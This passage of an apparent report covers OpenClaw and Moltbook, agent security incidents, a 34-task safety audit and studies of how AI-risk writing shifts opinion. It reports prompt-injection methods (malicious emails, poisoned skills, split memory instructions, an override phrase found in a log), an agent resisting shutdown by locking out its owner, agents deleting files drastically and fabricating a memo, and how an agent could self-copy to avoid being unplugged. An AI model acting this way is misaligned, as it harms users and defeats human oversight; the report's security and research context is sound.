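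Four months later, in the November update, they were less detached. They called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They now expected companies to have a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, and did not think those companies were on track to align it.

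## OpenClaw and Moltbook, 2026

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, wrote OpenClaw because he wanted an AI assistant to manage his digital life. He didn't intend it as a warning, and he let anyone download the code. By February 2026 thousands of people were running these assistants, many with access to their owners' email and files, and some of the assistants were posting about the end of humanity on a forum for AI agents. Like AutoGPT, OpenClaw was working code that many people read as a sketch of something more dangerous.

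### A weekend project with three names

Steinberger recalled on the OpenClaw blog that the software began as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. According to xevol's *OpenClaw* (2026), a machine-written summary of Steinberger's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he built the first prototype in an hour by connecting WhatsApp to an existing coding agent. Willison (2026) dates the first code to 25 November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger kept going because the agent solved problems he had not programmed it to solve, such as transcribing voice messages.

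He first called the assistant Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. The assistant then became Moltbot, a reference to how lobsters shed their shells. That name lasted three days. Morph's *Clawdbot* (2026) dates the change to OpenClaw to 30 January 2026. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, scammers used the first renaming to launch a fake cryptocurrency that reached a value of $16 million.

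*Agents Unleashed* reports that the program spread in late January after a post on Hacker News, a technology site. By 30 January it had more than 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. By mid-February it had 196,000 stars, more than AutoGPT had collected in three and a half years. Hobbyists bought so many Mac Minis to run their agents that the computers sold out. Those purchases are better evidence of real use than GitHub stars, which are free to give.

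### How the assistant works

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer but usually sends its prompts to a model hosted by a company such as Anthropic. The user talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. Someone on a train could text it a request to check them in for Friday's flight, and the scaffold on their home computer would run the usual loop and send the boarding pass to their phone. The agent's memory is stored in plain text files, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality.

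Users can add skills to OpenClaw, which are small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for a particular job. People share skills on the site ClawHub, including ones for organising files, trading on financial markets and arranging dates. OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat" that runs the model at set intervals, so the agent can start a task without anyone sending it a message.

### A forum for AI agents

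Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. Owners give their agents a skill file with instructions to visit every few hours and suggestions for what to write about. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days and were soon producing nearly 43,000 posts a day.

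Moltbook became famous for its alarming posts. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* describes agents claiming to be conscious, inventing secret languages, preaching a new religion and planning a "total purge" of humanity. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Such posts were mostly rarer than the headlines suggested. Before a security breach took the site offline, hostility to humanity appeared in 0.43% of the posts Li studied and the religion, Crustafarianism, in 0.51%, though about 10% touched on consciousness. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that about a third of all messages copied popular templates and more than 93% of comments got no reply.

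The strange posts also have an ordinary explanation. Language models learn from human writing, including Reddit threads and stories about rebellious machines. Fortune pointed out that agents that ask for a private channel may only be imitating Reddit users, who often ask to continue a conversation in private. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, warned that Moltbook gave many AIs a "shared fictional context", which would make role-play hard to distinguish from anything else.

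Role-play can still have real effects. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander argued that an agent that pretends to write a program, and produces one that works, has written a program. Willison describes a case soon afterward in which Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting library, rejected code from an agent that apparently ran on OpenClaw. Whether or not it was playing a character, the agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of "prejudice".

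### How much people wrote

The security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database and found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* also reports that anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a simple program, and that the site could not check whether a poster was an AI. The number of agents was therefore weak evidence of how many were active or independent.

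Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had shared a post calling for spaces that humans could not observe. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it.

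Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to measure human direction on a larger scale by looking at when agents posted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, but an owner may prompt it by hand at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and counted a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3. Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

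Li also traced six popular themes to the first agent to post about each. None of those agents was clearly autonomous, but only three posted irregularly. The agent that made the first anti-human post fell between regular and irregular, and Li could not classify the other two from the timing data.

Irregular timing is weak evidence of human direction. At each heartbeat the model's output determines whether the agent posts, so an agent that often stays silent will look irregular without anyone prompting it. An owner can also dictate the content of posts that appear at regular intervals. In the first version of the paper, Li reported that timing agreed with other signs of human involvement, such as the content of the posts and the accounts of the owners. In the revised version, which covered more than twice as many posts, Li found no significant link between them.

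The main remaining test is a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. Li explains the results in two incompatible ways. In one passage, Li writes that human-operated agents returned first because the others had to wait for their owners to notice the problem. In another, Li writes that the autonomous agents returned first because they needed no help. Li makes a good case that people shaped much of what became famous, but the study's percentages are rough guesses.

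Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, judged that AI had written 87.3% of a sample of posts and people 6%, but the human posts drew about 42% of the comments. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* relied mainly on a language model to judge the 1,000 most popular posts, and concluded that people had probably written two thirds of them. Both estimates could be roughly right if AI wrote most of the posts and people wrote many of the popular ones. Neither figure measures how often an owner told an agent what to write about.

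### First reactions and second thoughts

Karpathy at first called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but soon also called it a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had tried it only on an isolated system and "even then I was scared". In a post quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook*, Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of reactions, Karpathy conceded that he might be overhyping the site as it stood, but maintained that he was not overhyping large networks of agents in principle. He thought such networks might spread viruses made of text and have other effects that were hard to predict.

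Gary Marcus, who had dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction the year before, was alarmed for a different reason. He called OpenClaw "a weaponized aerosol" because people were giving an insecure program access to their passwords. That worry does not depend on believing that AGI is near. Stewart's debunking is more credible because his institute exists to warn about AI. He still took the possibility of scheming AI seriously, according to *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*.

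Some people said Moltbook had changed their minds. One commenter wrote that it had moved them from seeing AI as "a potential threat worth monitoring" to "dear God, what have we done?" The columnist Ross Douthat observed that stories of AI doom had usually involved a single godlike intelligence, whereas Moltbook suggested that a group of moderately capable AIs could radicalise itself. Both reacted in the first days, before many of the corrections. Neither said when AI would gain any particular ability, so their statements show a change in concern but not in timelines.

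Moltbook was famous so briefly that measuring its effect on wider public concern would require asking the same poll question in mid-January and again in February.

Mowshowitz was delighted with Moltbook, which he called a wake-up call and a valuable experiment. He had argued in 2023 that people should learn from weak agents before stronger ones arrived. He thought it mattered little whether somebody had faked a particular post, because agents had behaved similarly elsewhere. That may be true for researchers who know the other cases, but a newspaper reader who learns that the frightening post was an advertisement may trust the next warning less.

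The incident closest to the paperclip maximizer involved an agent with the goal "save the environment". Its owner reported that it flooded Moltbook with advice to save water, locked him out of his accounts when he tried to stop it, and kept going until a friend unplugged the computer. In 2023, Seth Herd thought people would learn more from this kind of demonstration, in which a harmless goal leads to a harmful step. But Mowshowitz guessed that somebody had staged the incident for attention and then partly lost control, so it is poor evidence about how agents behave.

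A commenter under his post worried about agents that nobody could unplug. An OpenClaw agent's goals and memories are stored in text files, so it could copy itself by sending them to a rented server and opening a new account with a model company. It would not have to steal the model's weights, one of the hard parts of self-copying in *RepliBench*, but the company could close the account. An agent using an open model would avoid that risk but would need a computer powerful enough to run the model.

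### Stolen keys and poisoned skills

OpenClaw has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. A malicious email could therefore instruct the agent to forward its owner's passwords. Ma (2026) reported in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* that the security firm Palo Alto Networks had added long-term memory as a fourth danger on 29 January. An attacker can split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces, which the agent saves and later puts together.

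Moltbook was easy to break into. Its founder had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" because AI had written it all. Within minutes, Wiz's researchers found a key in the website's public code that opened the whole database. They could read login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. They could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions for every agent that read them. Moltbook's team finished fixing the problem about three hours after Wiz first contacted them.

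Criminals concentrated on skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes a Koi Research audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%. Some stole passwords, and others gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Automatic scanning is an unreliable defence. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 submitted skills. In more than 80% of the cases where one scanner reported a malicious skill, the other two missed it or disagreed, and all three agreed on only 0.69%.

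Defenders responded quickly. The release that introduced the OpenClaw name included 34 security changes. In March, *ClawKeeper* (2026) presented a tool that searches an agent's logs for attacks. In one case, the tool found a message telling the agent to "forget all security restrictions" and fetch a private key. By May, the survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) could cite work by Snyk, Trend Micro, VirusTotal and several academic teams.

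Only part of this work will protect other agents. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported weaknesses by type and found that access problems made up 35.3% and exposed systems or data 18.4%. Many of these are ordinary software mistakes, such as weak authentication, and correcting them mainly helps OpenClaw's users. Injection made up another 16.7%. Any agent that reads text from strangers faces prompt injection, which Steinberger called an unsolved industry-wide problem.

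### An audit of 34 tasks

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, tested how the assistant handled 34 risky tasks, most of them adapted from existing safety tests. They ran the tasks on a real computer with MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, and logged every message and action. An automated judge and human reviewers assessed whether each run was safe and agreed on all 34. About 59% of the runs were safe, but the results varied greatly by type of risk.

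| What the tasks tested | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 100% |
| Care in routine work | 75% |
| Misleading the user | 71% |
| Resisting malicious instructions | 57% |
| Pursuing open-ended goals | 50% |
| Handling ambiguous requests | 0% |

In one ambiguous task, a user in a hurry asked the agent to delete the large files slowing things down, without saying which ones mattered. The folder could contain both disposable copies and important archives. In every task of this kind, the agent guessed and took drastic action instead of asking. In another test, the agent received an empty PDF and wrote a policy memo "based on the document". Hu and colleagues found that adding an instruction to the agent's memory to put honesty before finishing the job greatly reduced this kind of deception.

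Hu and colleagues tested only a few tasks of each type and chose ones likely to cause trouble, so 41% is not the failure rate in everyday use. But even rare failures add up for an assistant that works all day. If each task independently has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tasks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

### OpenAI hires the developer

On 15 February, 18 days after Moltbook opened, Sam Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI "to drive the next generation of personal agents". *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source, with OpenAI's support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached Steinberger, who had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project. Steinberger wrote that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use".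 He said this would require access to the newest models and more thought about safety.

Altman expected the work to become a core part of OpenAI's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. In September OpenAI announced Dots, personal agents that are always on and can message their users first. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes each Dot as a continuous chat with GPT-6 Astra that hands tasks to other agents. By then Meta and several start-ups were building rival assistants.

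The hire is the best-documented effect of OpenClaw's release, because Altman publicly gave the reason for it. The hire probably brought better personal agents to market sooner, but by months at most. OpenAI already had a coding agent, and start-ups such as Adept had been working on AI assistants since before AutoGPT. Companies may have learned more from OpenClaw about their customers than about engineering. Despite his warnings, Willison found it hard to ignore how much value people were getting by "throwing caution to the wind".

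OpenClaw and Moltbook also improved preparedness, though much of the security work fixed dangers they had created. The more lasting benefit is evidence about attacks on agents in ordinary homes, which laboratory tests could not easily provide. Steinberger may have brought some of that experience to OpenAI. Both effects seem modest, and it is unclear which is larger.

### The AutoGPT design with a stronger model

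OpenClaw has the same basic design as AutoGPT, with a loop, a memory and tools around somebody else's model. Its messaging apps and heartbeat make it more convenient, but they don't help a model plan. Yet OpenClaw cleared inboxes and checked people in for flights, while AutoGPT got stuck repeating searches. Mowshowitz noted that most agents on Moltbook ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4. If Steinberger really built his prototype in an hour, the scaffold was even easier to build than BabyAGI's, which took three days.

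The model was therefore the main bottleneck to making such an agent work, but this does not explain why agents became popular in January 2026. As Mowshowitz pointed out, Claude Code could already do much of what OpenClaw did, without causing a comparable sensation. One user, half joking, blamed Moltbook on companies that had held back from the public and created "capability overhangs", and wrote that it "should have happened in 24". People had lacked an assistant that they could text from a phone and were willing to trust with their accounts. Steinberger's scaffold supplied one, so it affected when the public noticed capable agents more than when such agents became possible.

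A direct test would run AutoGPT's 2023 code with a 2026 model, and OpenClaw with the original GPT-4, on the same tasks. Hu and colleagues used one model and one scaffold throughout, so their audit cannot separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

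## What experiments and surveys show about changing minds

People's own accounts of how *Superintelligence*, AutoGPT or Moltbook changed their minds lack a comparison with similar people who never came across them. In an experiment, researchers can make that comparison by randomly assigning people to read either a warning or something else, so the groups differ only by chance and by what they read.

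### Four texts for 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in this way. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About a tenth (111) responded, and two thirds of the respondents were academics.

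They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, read a short text, and rated the statements again. Field assigned the texts at random:

- the excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid story about the near future
- a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had shared some of Bostrom's concerns
- part of Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mostly with other technologies
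- a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

After the reading, people agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field judged the evidence too weak to show that the texts had any effect. Readers of the *Wired* article reacted much like readers of the warnings, so some of the small change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

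Readers found Russell's piece the most convincing. One reader, who had evidently read the Aschenbrenner excerpt, compared its "OOM-level improvements" to older predictions that computers would match the brain once they had enough transistors. None of the nine statements required readers to estimate a date. The closest was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with before the reading. The experiment therefore can't show whether Aschenbrenner's forecast changed anyone's timeline.

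Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, which limits what the results can rule out.

1. Before the reading, answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points.
2. People mostly repeat their earlier answers. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, which is only a guess, individual changes would have a standard deviation of 1.19 × √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.75 points.
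3. The difference between two groups of 22 would then have a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.75 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.44 points.

If two texts appeared to have the same effect, Field could rule out a true difference of half a point between them, but not a quarter of a point. Pooling all 87 readers reduces the margin of error to about 0.16 points, so an average shift of a quarter of a point across all the texts would probably have stood out. The excerpt did not convert large numbers of experts, but it could have had a modest effect that Field could not detect. The 24 people who left early add to the doubt, since the reading may have annoyed some of them.

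Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the ideas behind the warnings. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The concern may also have come first, since worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

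The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, which Field calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued over much the same division in 2012. An expert who holds a set of connected beliefs is unlikely to give them up after five minutes of reading.

### Warnings for the general public

Larger experiments with ordinary readers have found a small effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

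Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about either its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which is a smaller share of the scale and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The researchers found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than extinction whichever headlines they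 saw.

Field's comparison between texts would have missed an effect of roughly a quarter of a point, so the two studies are compatible, and experts may be no more stubborn than the public. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people read the headlines, and a shift that small could fade within days.

Longer texts may shift opinion more. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues asked 97 Americans in the first half of 2026 to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations fit the data, favoured a real change over no change by about 147,000 to 1.

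The readers also became less confident in safety testing, with odds of about 37 to 1 in favor of a drop. That result is less reliable because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set invited gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the reading had no effect. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their minds about people losing control of AI, the belief closest to the subject of most architectural sketches. Expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed.

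Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Another 718 people, who read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, could have served as a control group. They took part in the main experiment, in which half the articles described AI in human terms, for instance by mentioning how models "think", and half did not. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. Readers of a sketch may therefore care more about what the AI does in it than about whether the author writes as if the AI had a mind.

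### An evening at Harvard

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers set it to work on hard problems, but it has goals they never intended. Sable escapes their control, gathers money, computers and human helpers, and eventually drives humanity extinct. The plot resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*.

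Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 discussing objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. They could match both answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

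People gave their estimates by choosing one of seven ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because it moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%).

| How much people had already heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
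|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved the most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts did not move less simply because their estimates were already high. But the 20% of experts who moved down were two people, and Kestin and Soares treat that result as tentative. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just heard surprising arguments might underestimate how much they had known before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

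The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and even before the talk, 93% of matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The figure was 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. People already inclined to worry may be easier to persuade than a random group of Americans, or they may have less to learn. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who were unimpressed were more likely to leave without answering, the average shift would look too big.

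There was no control group either. After an hour with the speaker, listeners may give a higher number out of politeness, even anonymously, or because they have reconsidered a hasty first guess. Kestin and Soares could have measured this by giving both surveys to people who had signed up for the same talk on a later date. If those people's average had risen by two points before they heard the talk, the talk would account for about four of the six points. The survey also can't show which part of the evening persuaded people, so it provides no separate evidence about the story of Sable.

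### Eight weeks of argument

A short talk may not be enough to change settled views. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a much longer exercise. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all specialists in the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events.

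Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers might bring them closer together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

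Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart. The five-point drop did not come mainly from the sceptics' arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because GPT-4, a working system, had led policymakers and the public to pay more attention to AI risk.

The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would report by 2030 that an AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

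Their example of a useful question shows why the gap would close so slowly. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the sceptic's estimate more than triples to 3.37%, which is still far below 25%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The weighted average is still 1%, as consistency requires (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1).

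People can also be wrong about what would persuade them. By 2026 researchers had got a model to copy itself to other computers, although they had told it to do so and the defences were weak. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics respond to such evidence as they said they would.

The two groups disagreed partly about timing. When the question covered a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. A sketch that dates the danger to 2027 therefore conflicts with the sceptics' views on timing, where the two sides differ most.

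### Researchers and officials before and after ChatGPT

The largest recorded change in experts' timelines came between two surveys taken little more than a year apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. AI Impacts, a research group in California, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date by which respondents gave this an even chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

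Different people answered each time. In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers who had published at either of two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the next survey went to authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. If authors at the added venues expected AI sooner, the median would have moved without anyone changing their mind. But the questions were nearly identical, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the wider group gave similar answers on extinction, so most of the shift is probably real. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

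Although the dates moved, the researchers' estimates of danger changed little. AI Impacts found that the median researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at about 5% in both 2016 and 2023. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, so a committed minority of worried researchers can't have produced that figure. ChatGPT may have convinced many researchers that powerful AI was closer without making the typical researcher think it was more dangerous.

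Local politicians in the United States became more worried. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. With samples of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 6 points, far less than the overall rise of 18 points.

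The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected a good overall effect and 35% a bad one. A year later, 22% expected a good effect and 55% a bad one. But the second survey took place in May and June 2023, after ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, AutoGPT and months of news coverage. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out influences other than ChatGPT.

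Surveying the same people twice at least ensures that a shift in the results isn't due to different people answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose less, from 7.18 to 7.25.

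Some individual forecasts changed more than these averages. Of the 264, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. A system or text that alarms some people and reassures others, as AutoGPT did, can leave the average almost unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, OpenClaw, Moltbook and several much stronger models all appeared between the two rounds, and any of them could have contributed to the rise. *AI 2027* came out before the first round, so there is no record of the panel's views before it. In the later round, the experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050. This doesn't show that researchers' timelines have lengthened since 2023, when the estimate was 2047, because the Forecasting Research Institute defined the milestone differently and asked different people. The institute has since asked the panel about AI-caused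 catastrophes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the answers could eventually show whether members' fears change when their AGI forecasts do.

### Systems against texts

Working systems seem to have moved opinion more than texts have. Forecast dates and support for regulation shifted a great deal in the year of ChatGPT, whereas experiments with warnings have mostly found small effects or no clear ones. The sceptical forecasters said demonstrations would persuade them where theory had not. Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who were far from sceptical, also cited new models or measurements of them as reasons for moving their forecasts earlier.

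The comparison is biased against texts, however. Field's experts read for a few minutes, while the officials were surveyed the second time half a year after ChatGPT's release. People also read a great deal about ChatGPT in those months. An official who had never opened a chatbot could have been persuaded to favour regulation by a newspaper article on the pause letter, and would be counted in the survey as someone ChatGPT had changed. A text may also be more persuasive once a system has made it believable, as ARC Evals' account of self-copying AI was after GPT-4.

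Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to use a capable agent for an hour, read a scenario, do both, or do neither, and then asking everyone the same questions a month later. If answers varied as much as they did among Field's experts, each group would need about 16 × (1.19 / 0.25)² ≈ 360 people for an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference. The total would be about 1,450 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for any one of their experiments.

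Even an experiment of that size would provide little evidence about the rare readers who matter most. Holden Karnofsky's change of mind after *Superintelligence* helped redirect a large grant-maker, but in a survey it would have counted as one answer. If one in 10,000 of the *AI 2027* website's nearly one million early visitors had changed careers or reallocated a budget, that would be about 100 people, far too few for any of these surveys to detect.

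## Whether publishing speeds up building or preparation

The few readers who act on a sketch may do opposite things, with one funding research on self-copying agents and another trying to build one. Surveys can hardly detect either kind of reader, so an author deciding whether to publish has to rely mostly on argument.

### Bostrom's information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, such as wrong dates in a scenario, which may also do harm. The paper does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so a sketch can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing.

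Several of his categories apply to sketches:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The prompts that Daniel Kang's group withheld from its papers on hacking agents are a mild example.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled builder needs. Running a language model in a loop is such an idea, and a working demonstration assures other builders that it can be done.
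- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless methods to choose from, and a warning about the most damaging one shortens the search.
- An evocation hazard comes from the way someone presents the facts. A vivid story can stir up a reader who would have stayed calm through a dry account of the same events.

Publishing a sketch can draw attention to a dangerous idea even when the idea is already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and it weakens the common defence that a sketch contained nothing new. AutoGPT revealed no secret, because *ReAct* had already described the agent loop, but it got thousands of people to try the idea. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban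 it.

### Ten authors with the same idea

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a simple model to show that well-meaning people can publish too much even if none of them is biased. Suppose ten people independently think of the same design, and each publishes it if they estimate that doing so would do more good than harm. Whether the design gets published then depends only on the most optimistic of the ten estimates.

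Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, meaning it does more harm than good. Each author's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.

1. An author publishes only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16.
2. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.8413¹⁰, or about 0.18.
3. At least one of them therefore publishes with a probability of about 0.82.

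With only four authors, the probability is already about a half.

Real authors read the same forums and talk to the same people, so their errors are not independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that at least one of the ten publishes falls to about 0.54. If all ten make the same error, it falls to 0.16, the same as for a single author. But shared errors also make a vote less useful. A majority of the ten would wrongly favour publishing about 0.2% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 8% of the time if the correlation were 0.5.

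Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their reasoning, defer to a vote or an existing rule, or require a higher estimate before acting. The last remedy works even for people who can't communicate. They calculated that four people should each act only on an estimate above about 1, under certain assumptions about how good such ideas usually are. If the ten authors adopted that threshold, the probability that someone publishes the harmful design would fall from 0.82 to about 0.21. A design truly worth +1 would still almost certainly be published, since each author would have an even chance of publishing it and only one needs to.

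Ozyrus, who kept his agent design to himself for about a year, was in this position and didn't know how many others were. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in a similar position in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and told his colleagues about his idea, which set off Britain's bomb project. He had correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments.

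In the model, everyone cares only about the common good. People who publish sketches may also gain personally, as Peter Steinberger did when OpenAI hired him after he released OpenClaw. The prospect of such gains makes overpublishing more likely.

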